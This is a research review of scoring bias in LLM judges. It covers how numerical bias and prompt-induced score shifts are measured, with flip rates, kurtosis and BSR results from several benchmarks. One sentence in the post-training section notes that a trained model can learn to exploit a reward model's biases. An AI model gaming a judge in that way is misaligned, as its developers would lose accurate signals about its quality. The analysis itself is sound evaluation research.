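# Can instruction tuning reduce scoring bias in LLM judges without weakening their instruction-following?

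## What are scoring bias and instruction-following in an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares texts. Researchers use judges to rank chatbots and to assess summaries, translations and essays, and developers use them to supply the reward when training other models. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count how many words a text shares with a reference text, which works poorly when many different answers would be good. A judge can work without a reference, costs much less than human graders, and lets its user set the criteria in plain language.

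But the scores have systematic faults. A judge gives certain scores too often, and its score can change when the user alters a detail of the prompt that has no bearing on quality. More training might reduce this bias, but it could also weaken the judge's ability to follow the instructions in its prompt, which it needs to be usable. Models acquire much of that ability in the last phase of their training, which may also cause some of the bias. Whether training can remove the bias without weakening the ability depends a good deal on what "bias", "training" and "instruction-following" mean.

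### How a judge produces a score

A scoring prompt has up to four parts. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, list them as a task description, the item to grade, a rubric and, optionally, a reference answer with its own score attached. A rubric is a set of explicit criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, add that the criteria should be separable and that each should allow an independent, repeatable check. In a scoring prompt the rubric often has one line for each score. Here is an invented example, shorter than most real ones and without a reference answer:

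> **Task:** Grade the summary for coherence. Reply with one integer from 1 to 5 and nothing else.
>
> **Rubric:** 1 = disconnected sentences; 2 = a topic but no order; 3 = some order, with gaps; 4 = well ordered, with minor lapses; 5 = each sentence follows from the last.
>
> **Article:** (text of the article)
>
> **Summary:** (text of the summary)
>
> **Score:**

A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. After the word "Score:" a well-behaved judge puts nearly all the probability on the five digits. Suppose it does so for two summaries of the same article:

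| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Summary B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The simplest way to get a score is to take the likeliest digit (the mode), which gives both summaries a 4. The alternative is the probability-weighted mean,

$$s = \sum_{y} y \, p(y),$$

where $y$ runs over the permitted scores and $p(y)$ is the probability of each. Summary A then gets 3.63 and summary B gets 4.06, so a difference that the mode had hidden becomes visible.

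Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and the mode on sets of answer pairs for which people had marked the better answer. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, in large part because the mode often produces ties. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored answers one by one on a nine-point scale, the mode gave both answers the same score in 35% of the pairs. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually did better than the single most likely score. The advantage shrinks if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because by the end of the reasoning most of the probability is on one digit. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution, on a scale converted to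 run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, but a user can still approximate the mean score by running the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero and averaging the results. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Low values concentrate the probability on the most likely token, and at zero the model always picks that token. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) averaged ten scores per text, sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

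The description so far applies to generative judges, which write their verdicts as text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that a discriminative judge, or reward model, instead maps an instruction and a response to a single number. It has no digit tokens to overuse and typically no rubric whose order could affect the score, so scoring bias, as defined below, is mainly a problem of generative judges.

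### The stages of post-training

Every such judge begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given the prompt above, a base model may produce a digit or write a second article, since both are plausible continuations. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this initial training.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains a model on pairs of instructions and good answers. It raises the probability of each answer token, given the instruction and the preceding answer tokens, by minimising $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$. For a judge, the instructions are scoring prompts and the answers are reference verdicts, often with a written justification. The standard loss treats a score like any other token, regardless of its numerical value. If the reference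 score is 4, the loss is the same whether the model wrongly places a given amount of probability on 5 or on 1.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $r$ so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ equals $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then adjust the language model towards answers with a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model. The reward model in RLHF is a discriminative judge, and Zhou and colleagues warn that its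 biases can become spurious rewards that the trained model learns to exploit.

Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward replaces the learned reward with a test. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Chen and colleagues report that this works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can establish correctness, but is difficult to extend to open-ended writing, where no program can. Judging falls between the two, because a program can check whether the judge's score matches a reference score even though it can't verify that a summary deserves a 4. The training data also doesn't need example explanations, because the judge can develop its own reasoning by trial.

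The question of bias in judges concerns all of these stages, although people often frame it as one about "instruction tuning". A model released with "Instruct" in its name has often gone through preference tuning as well. Sato and colleagues use "alignment" to mean instruction tuning and preference tuning together, and they compare base models with their publicly released post-trained versions. The developers of those models had not disclosed their full methods and data, so this comparison cannot show which stage caused an effect.

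### Two forms of scoring bias

Numerical bias is a judge's tendency to give certain scores too often, whatever the text. When Sato and colleagues asked post-trained models to grade translations from 0 to 9, the scores clustered around 8 for most language pairs, even though the human grades for those pairs had quite different distributions. The favoured number varies with the model and the scale. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) found that two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) gave their highest logit to 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, while human graders of the same summaries most often chose 3.

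The words "whatever the text" matter in this definition because giving the same score often isn't always bias. If most of the translations in a set deserve an 8, a judge that mostly answers 8 may be scoring them correctly, or it may be giving 8 regardless of quality. Its scores would look accurate on that set either way, so distinguishing the two requires a set with a different spread of quality.

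Prompt-induced score shift is a change in score caused by an irrelevant change to the scoring prompt. For example, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 leaves every criterion the same, but when Li and colleagues did this, Qwen3-8B changed its score for 46% of the responses in one benchmark. They also tried replacing the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals, and adding a reference answer with a score attached. Adding a reference answer fits the definition less well, because the answer carries real information about what a good response looks like. A full-mark reference brought the judges closer to human graders, so some of the shift it causes is legitimate.

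The literature uses "scoring bias" for both phenomena. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, use it to mean a preference for specific numbers, which they trace by asking a model for random integers with no text to grade. Li and colleagues use it to mean a shift in scores when the prompt changes. It makes sense to use the term for both, since they can interact. Fujinuma had models grade summaries on five-point scales numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. The rank correlation between Qwen2.5-14B's coherence scores and the human ones was 0.47 on the 1-to-5 scale and 0.31 on the 2-to-6 scale. A fixed preference for one digit could produce such a drop, because 2 means "second worst" on the first scale and "worst" on the second. In that case, a numerical bias would show up as a prompt-induced shift. Still, fixing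 one bias would not necessarily fix the other, because a judge can spread its scores well over the scale and still change them when the rubric is reordered.

### Bias, error and noise

Both forms belong to a larger family, judgment bias, which covers any systematic effect of task-irrelevant features on a verdict. Most research on it concerns comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two responses and may favour the longer one, or the one that comes first. Zhou and colleagues give the clearest formulation. Let $I$ be an instruction, $R_i$ the responses to it, $C$ the surrounding context of the judgment, and $Q(I, R_i)$ the quality of a response at the task. An ideal judge $J$ satisfies

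$$J(I, \{R_i\}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\}),$$

so that the verdict depends on task-related quality and nothing else. Real verdicts also depend on irrelevant attributes of the responses, which they write as $Z_i$, and on the context $C$. A judge is biased when changes in $Z_i$ or $C$ systematically change the verdict while every $Q$ stays fixed.

Bias is different from plain error. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a response claims that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers it to the correct answer has misjudged $Q$ through lack of knowledge or faulty reasoning, without being misled by an irrelevant cue. If a response claims that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 and cites an invented reference work, a judge that accepts the claim only when the citation is present is biased, while one that accepts it either way is making an error. For this reason, Zhou and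 colleagues' own measure, BSR, starts from verdicts that were correct before the cue was added.

Li and colleagues formally define bias less carefully, as any difference between the score under an altered prompt and the gold score, which is a reference score from humans or a stronger model. By that definition, a judge that gives a response 3 under every ordering of the rubric is biased if human graders gave it 4, even though its score never changed. Their flip rate avoids this problem because it compares the judge's scores under altered prompts with its own scores under the original prompt.

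The formulation needs two amendments before it suits scoring. First, quality has to mean quality by the criteria in the rubric. The rubric's content is a relevant part of the prompt, since the score should change if the user replaces "coherence" with "factual accuracy". Only the order, the labels and similar details of presentation count as extraneous. Second, the score has to change when quality changes. This amendment addresses numerical bias, which is a harder problem because a judge that gave every text a 4 would satisfy the original equation, a constant being a valid function of quality. The problem is less visible in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, where the judge chooses the better of two responses.

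The remaining confound is noise, since a judge may give the same text a different score when the same prompt runs twice, even at temperature zero. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering of rubrics, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. On 1,600 summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same grade under both numberings 81% of the time and gpt-5.4 did so 82% of the time. When the original prompt was run again, Gemma repeated its own grade 98% of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86%. Most of the disagreement in gpt-5.4 was therefore instability that would have appeared without the reversal, whereas nearly all of Gemma's came from the reversal.

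### What "following instructions" means for a judge

At the most basic level, instruction-following means replying in a valid format, either one integer within the range or a correctly structured record, with no extra prose. Software can largely enforce this. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that spans several cognitive domains, forces its judges' replies into a fixed schema so that a program can parse them. Where nothing enforces the format, the way researchers handle invalid replies affects the data. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, retries malformed verdicts and reports those that remain unreadable as failures. Sato and colleagues discard non-numerical replies and change out-of-range numbers to the nearest end of the scale. Fujinuma records an unreadable reply as the lowest score, so a formatting failure appears in the results as a harsh grade.

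Rubric adherence is the degree to which the judge applies the criteria, scale and format set out in the prompt. It requires more than correct formatting, because a perfectly formatted reply can still give a score that isn't based on the rubric. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges, cites experiments in which models frequently graded by their own understanding of a criterion and disregarded the definition in the prompt. Kim and colleagues test one component of adherence, "semantic faithfulness", the principle that rubrics with the same meaning should yield the same scores. On this view, a prompt-induced shift in scores is a lapse in rubric adherence, and training that removes it could improve this kind of instruction-following.

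Instruction tuning could also remove the shift by making the judge ignore the rubric. Its scores would then stay the same whether the rubric's order or the criteria themselves changed. Unless a judge's scores still respond to relevant changes, their stability under irrelevant ones is not evidence that it follows the rubric.

General instruction-following is how well a model carries out instructions of every kind, such as writing a letter in under a hundred words or translating a table without altering its layout. It differs from the skill that *RubricEval* (2026) measures, which is judging whether someone else's text has followed an instruction. A model might reliably check a word limit in other texts but exceed it in its own. Authors do not always say which ability they mean. Post-trained models usually grade more accurately than base models despite having a numerical bias. Sato and colleagues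 credit this to better instruction-following, but they measured how concentrated the scores were and how well they correlated with human grades. Their results do not show whether the gain came from tidier output, closer attention to the criteria or broader competence.

The question therefore has to specify a bias, a training stage and an ability. It asks whether supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning can reduce numerical bias, prompt-induced score shift or both without lowering rubric adherence or general instruction-following. The training may be applied to a dedicated judge or to a general model that people later use as one. The answer may well differ between combinations, and so does the loss of ability that a user can accept. A company that uses a model only as a grader can accept some loss of its letter-writing skill, but a developer who changes the post-training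 of a general assistant cannot.

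## How large is scoring bias, and how is it measured?

Measuring scoring bias before and after training can show whether training reduced it, but the answer can depend on the measure used. A judge may change nearly half of its scores when the order of the rubric changes and still agree with human graders about as well as it did with the original order.

### Measures of bias and accuracy

The simplest measure of prompt-induced score shift is the flip rate, the share of items whose score changes when the prompt does. Let $s_i^{(0)}$ be the judge's score for item $i$ under the original prompt and $s_i^{(p)}$ its score under an altered prompt $p$. For $n$ items, Li and colleagues define the flip rate and the mean absolute deviation as

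$$\mathrm{FR}^{(p)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[s_i^{(p)} \neq s_i^{(0)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{MAD}^{(p)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|s_i^{(p)} - s_i^{(0)}\right|,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a judge gives five texts the scores 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 under one prompt and 4, 5, 5, 3, 2 after a change of prompt. The second text gains one point and the fifth loses two. The flip rate is 2/5, or 40%, and the mean absolute deviation is (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6. Dividing the deviation by the flip rate gives 1.5, the average size of a change among the scores that changed. The mean score, meanwhile, only moves from 4.0 to 3.8 because the two changes partly cancel, so anyone who compared averages alone would see little.

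Neither measure involves a gold score. To measure accuracy, researchers usually correlate the judge's scores with gold scores. Pearson's $r$ measures how close the relationship between the two sets of scores is to a straight line, and Spearman's $\rho$ does the same for their ranks. Both run from −1 to 1. They don't detect uniform harshness, because a judge that scored every text one point below the human graders would have a perfect correlation.

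Numerical bias shows in the distribution of the scores. One can simply count how often the judge gives each score and compare the counts with the human ones, as Li and colleagues do. Kurtosis condenses the shape of the distribution into one number,

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2\right)^2},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean score. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some software subtracts 3 and calls the result excess kurtosis. A judge that gives each score from 1 to 5 equally often has a kurtosis of 1.7. One that gives 80% of texts a 4, 10% a 3 and 10% a 5 has a kurtosis of 5, so a high value can be a sign that the scores cluster around one number.

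Kurtosis is an imperfect sign of scoring bias. If a judge gave half the texts a 1 and half a 5, its kurtosis would be 1, the lowest possible value, even though it overused two scores. If a judge always answered 4, its kurtosis would be undefined because the formula's denominator would be zero. Kurtosis also doesn't show which score the judge prefers, and it means little without the kurtosis of human scores for the same texts.

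For verdicts on pairs of responses, Zhou and colleagues use the Bias Sensitivity Rate, or BSR. If $y_i$ is the correct preference for pair $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}}$ are the judge's verdicts before and after the researchers add an irrelevant cue, then

$$\mathrm{BSR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i \,\wedge\, \hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}} \neq y_i\right]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i\right]}.$$

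Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, judged 3,777 of 4,504 pairs correctly, and 384 of those verdicts became wrong when the cue was present, which gives a BSR of 10.2%. BSR doesn't count the 291 verdicts that went from wrong to right. Random variation would produce roughly equal numbers of both changes, so the difference between the two counts is better evidence of a systematic effect than BSR alone. Zhou and colleagues tested this difference with McNemar's test, which compares paired outcomes, and found it significant for every general-purpose judge. But Claude's difference is only 93 verdicts, about a quarter of the 384, so noise may account for a good part of its BSR.

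### Changes to rubric order, labels and reference answers

The most detailed measurements of prompt-induced shift come from Li and colleagues, who had five judges grade 5,421 responses from four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks have human scores: BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses, with criteria written for each task) and FLASK (2,001 responses and twelve rubrics). MT Bench and Vicuna Bench have 320 responses each and no human scores, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to produce gold scores. It graded each response three times with a full-mark reference answer in the prompt, and they took the majority score. These gold scores are fallible, since GPT-4.1's scores on the two benchmarks with human scores had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.64 with the human ones.

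All judges ran at temperature zero and wrote feedback before giving an integer from 1 to 5. The original prompt listed the rubric from 1 up to 5 and had no reference answer. Li and colleagues then changed one thing at a time: the order of the rubric, the score labels or the reference answer. The flip rates on BiGGen Bench, in percent, were:

| Judge | Reversed rubric | Shuffled rubric | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Full-mark reference |
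|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |

The other three benchmarks gave similar results for the reversed rubric, with flip rates of 20% to 23% for GPT-4o and 32% to 44% for Qwen3-8B. Most of the changes were small. GPT-4o's mean absolute deviation on BiGGen Bench was 0.29, so the scores that changed moved by 1.2 points on average. New labels usually caused fewer flips than a new order, but Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on MT Bench, the highest flip rate in the study.

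The full-mark reference had the largest effect on four of the five judges, and on BiGGen Bench it changed more of GPT-4o's scores than any other judge's. Not all of this is bias, because a full-mark answer gives the judge useful information. The bias is clearer with lower-scoring references, which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced by alternately writing answers to fit each score from 1 to 4 and checking that they fit. Given one of these references, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to score the response close to the reference's own score, although a mediocre example is no evidence that another response is mediocre.

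Li and colleagues also counted how often each judge gave each score. Under the original prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Small gave 4 most often. Reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores hardly changed these tendencies, except in Qwen3-8B, but it did change which responses the other judges gave those scores to.

### How much of the shift is noise?

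Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the scoring deterministic, but they repeated only the gold scoring. They did not run the original prompt a second time, so their flip rates come without an estimate of how many scores would have changed with the same prompt.

The floor set by run-to-run variation can be well above zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured repeat-run flip rates at temperature zero of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1. It attributes the flips that remain at temperature zero to the way providers run their models, where small differences in floating-point arithmetic and in how the server groups requests can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, cites earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their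 verdicts at temperature zero and as few as 70% at temperature 1.

In their audit of reversed scales, Kim and colleagues also made repeat runs on BiGGen Bench itself. From the share of scores that stay the same in a repeat run, $A_{\text{floor}}$, they subtract the agreement between the original and the altered prompt, $A_{\text{flip}}$:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}.$$

This is the same as subtracting the repeat-run flip rate from the flip rate. On BiGGen Bench, two identical runs agreed on 97% of scores for Gemma-4-31B, 94% for gpt-4o-mini, 89% for gpt-5.4 and 81% for gpt-5-mini, though the estimates for the commercial models have wide confidence intervals. Agreement also depends on the scale. On MT-Bench, with ten possible scores, it was only 64% for both gpt-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B.

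If GPT-4o is about as consistent across repeated runs as gpt-4o-mini, roughly 6 of the 23.6 points in its flip rate are noise and the rest comes from the reversed rubric. For a judge as inconsistent as gpt-5-mini, noise could explain most of a flip rate that high. Qwen3-8B's 46% is too high to be explained by noise at any of these levels, but the smaller differences in the table, such as the few points between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, may just be noise.

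### Why stability is not accuracy

A judge can change many of its scores without becoming less accurate. GPT-4o changed a quarter of its scores when the rubric was in reverse order, but its rank correlation with the human scores on BiGGen Bench rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. The correlation rose for all five judges on this benchmark, including Qwen3-8B, which went from 0.509 to 0.522 while changing nearly half of its scores. On FLASK, three judges improved and two got slightly worse. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these correlations, and gains of one or two hundredths could be chance, so these gains are weak evidence that a reversed rubric is better.

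The likely reason is that the original prompt is not inherently more accurate than the altered one. Each version produces some scoring errors, so switching between them corrects some scores and makes others worse. These effects do not always cancel out. On Vicuna Bench, Qwen3-8B's correlation with GPT-4.1's gold scores fell from 0.664 to 0.550 under the reversed rubric.

A judge can also be stable without being accurate. One that always answers 4 has a flip rate and a mean absolute deviation of zero, but it is useless. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, found that cheap judges at temperature zero gave highly repeatable scores. But on three of the four essay sets, even the best judge came no closer to the human scores than two trained raters came to each other. Each judge tended to score either too harshly or too leniently, and running the prompt again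 only reproduced the same error more precisely.

A low flip rate can also mean that the judge isn't reading the rubric closely. Testing for this requires changing the criterion itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which a small language model rewrote each criterion to mean its opposite. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time. Gemma reversed its verdict in 16.8% of pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. Some of the rewritten criteria may have been faulty, since the researchers checked only a sample by hand, qualitatively, but that is unlikely to explain failures in more than two thirds of cases.

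### Position bias among rubric options

Flip rates show that the order of the rubric matters, but not how it affects the judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat a rubric as a multiple-choice question in which each score is an option, and ask whether judges favour options because of their position in the list. This is hard to isolate because scores are unevenly distributed even without position bias. If the rubric runs from 1 to 5 and the judge often picks the fourth line, it may favour the position, favour the number 4, or be grading good texts.

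Xu and colleagues had six open-weight judges grade four sets of texts, scoring each text ten times with the score options in a different order each time. Five of the orders are rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and five are rotations of the reverse. Every score appears twice in every position, so a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserve. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each of the two close to 20% of the time.

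This would help explain the flips that Li and colleagues saw, because a judge that favours the last option will tend to score higher when the rubric ends with 5 and lower when it ends with 1. The direction of the preference differs between models, so no single order suits every judge.

Xu and colleagues separate the influences with a statistical model. For text $i$, the appeal of score $\ell$ in position $s$ is

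$$u_{i\ell s} = \gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s,$$

where $\gamma_{i\ell}$ is how well the score fits the text, $\beta_\ell$ is a general leaning towards that score and $\alpha_s$ a leaning towards that position. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{u}$. In the terms used here, $\beta_\ell$ corresponds to numerical bias and $\alpha_s$ to one source of prompt-induced shift. The data ruled out $\alpha_s = 0$ in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The standard deviation of $\alpha_s$ across the positions was 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. A difference of 0.72 between two positions doubles the odds of the favoured one when the options are otherwise equally appealing.

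Position bias also varies with the number of options. Gemma-3-27B's bias, measured by Cramér's $V$ on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.066 with three options, 0.114 with five and 0.220 with nine. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five options. Sampling temperature made no difference to the bias. GPT-OSS-20B's bias on a set of short stories fell sharply between low and medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

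The order of the criteria can also affect scores when one prompt asks for scores on several, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria without changing the scale. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list. The largest gap between the best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B. Noise does not seem to explain this. One team that used DeepSeek-v4-Flash as its judge reports in the *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) that changing the order of the criteria moved the scores far more than repeating the run did.

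These shifts can change which response wins, even though they look modest as averages. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, first by scores averaged over the ten rubric orders and then by scores from ten runs of the standard order. The top candidate differed for 15% to 41% of the prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias on average, chose a different winner for 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may explain part of this difference. Ten runs at temperature zero are nearly identical and give whole-number scores, so candidates often tie, while averaging over different orders separates them. Whatever the cause, the scoring method would change the winner for a developer who uses the judge to select the best response or to reward a model in training.

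### What JudgeBiasBench measures

JudgeBiasBench, for which Zhou and colleagues devised BSR, covers twelve biases. Seven concern the surface of a response: its length, citations of authority, attractive formatting ("beauty"), assertive tone, agreement with the user (sycophancy), emotional tone, and concrete-looking detail. Two concern statements of the writer's gender or race. The other three change only how the responses are presented: which comes first, a claim that most people prefer one (bandwagon), and a phrase between the two that makes the second look like a considered revision of the first (superficial reflection).

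None of the twelve biases is scoring bias as defined here. Every test asks the judge to choose between two responses, so there are no numbers to overuse and no list of scores to reorder. The last three come closest, since they change only the context of the judgment. The benchmark is relevant because it offers the best-controlled measurements of judgment bias in general, and researchers have used it to test whether training reduces bias.

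To build it, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs per bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people had marked the better of two responses. For every bias except length, they kept only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one, so that length would not interfere. For the surface biases, Gemini-2.0-Flash removed the feature, such as a citation, from the better response and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. For gender and race, they put a statement of the writer's identity before the better response to test whether the judge penalizes the response for it. They then had Gemini-2.5-Pro compare the altered responses and discarded every pair for which it no longer agreed with the original human preference, which left 4,504 pairs. Two human annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95% had the intended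 feature and 97% kept the original order of quality.

The cue always works against the better response, so BSR indicates how easily a cue can mislead a judge, not how often this happens in ordinary use. The final check removes pairs on which Gemini-2.5-Pro changed its verdict, whether the rewriting had altered the quality or the cue had misled Gemini. The benchmark may therefore understate the bias of judges that share Gemini's weaknesses.

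The table below shows results for general-purpose judges, in percent. Accuracy is measured on the original pairs, and the last four columns give the BSR for selected biases.

| Judge | Accuracy | BSR, all biases | Length | Beauty | Bandwagon | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 11.8 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
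| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 22.2 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 26.9 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 52.8 |

Judges with nearly the same overall figure had quite different weaknesses. o4-mini was easily misled by length but hardly by majority opinion, while Kimi-K2 was easily misled by majority opinion but hardly by length. No judge was robust to every bias. Even for Claude, the best overall, attractive formatting turned more than a fifth of its correct verdicts into wrong ones.

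The position test also shows that position bias can inflate accuracy figures. In the original version, the better response always came first, and Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 86.4% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for Claude. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the responses, Qwen3-8B misjudged 45.8% of the pairs it had previously judged correctly, so many of its correct verdicts had evidently come from a preference for the first response.

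### Strong, weak and recent judges

Stronger judges usually show less bias, and Li and colleagues recommend large, capable models for this reason. In the table above, the four most accurate judges have BSRs of 10% to 12%, and the other three have at least 22%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low BSRs of Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to reasoning before the verdict. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't among their reasoning models, did almost as well, so general capability may explain as much as reasoning does.

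A model's size alone does not reliably predict how biased its scores will be. GPT-OSS-120B had much less position bias among rubric options than GPT-OSS-20B, but Gemma-3-27B had more than Gemma-3-12B, and the two Qwen3.5 models hardly differed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the strength of the bias varies with the model family, not the number of parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, Li and colleagues found the 32-billion-parameter model much steadier than the 8-billion one under a reversed rubric, but the larger model's scores flipped more often on MT Bench when the labels were Roman numerals.

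The newest measurements concern the choice of scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen numerical scales and converted all scores to a 0-to-100 range. On the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. The effect was larger for writing and instruction-following tasks than for mathematics or code, where the answer is either right or wrong.

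The oddest results came from scales whose maximum was not a whole number. After scores were converted to a 100-point scale, 16% of those given on a scale from 6 to 7 differed from the reference by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A preference for round numbers would explain this, since a judge that answers 7 where it should answer 7.2 ends up 20 points too low. If so, this is another case where a bias toward certain numbers appears as a shift in scores when the prompt changes.

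However, GPT-5-mini repeated only about four fifths of its scores in the test on BiGGen Bench, so some of the 14.2% is probably noise. In one experiment with a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, its scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, differed from the reference by more than 10 points in 28.8% of cases. In another experiment with the same scale, the figure was only 13.8%. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, run-to-run variation can double the apparent effect.

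The same researchers extended the comparison to seventeen judges, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that stronger and larger models were generally less sensitive to the scale. These judges are the most recent in any study here, but no study includes the flagship models released in autumn 2026. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) examined judgment bias in the wider sense, testing twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the twelve chose the longer response more often than human annotators did.

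## Does post-training cause scoring bias?

Sato and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They graded the same texts with base models and the post-trained versions of those models, and concluded that post-training amplifies numerical bias. Their results support this conclusion well for two of the four models and poorly for one of the others. As the first section noted, the experiment can't separate the effects of the different stages of post-training. It also doesn't cover prompt-induced score shift, because the before-and-after comparison used only one prompt for each task.

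### Four models before and after post-training

Sato and colleagues had Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B grade three kinds of text on a scale from 0 to 9. The models graded 1,000 translations for each of seven language pairs, and about 3,400 to 3,800 grammar corrections in each of three sets, one English and two Japanese. They also graded how difficult a word is in its sentence, for 445 to 600 words in each of nine languages. The prompts described only the two ends of the scale and asked for a score without an explanation. Sato and colleagues averaged ten sampled scores for each text, then computed the kurtosis of these averages and their Pearson correlation with human scores.

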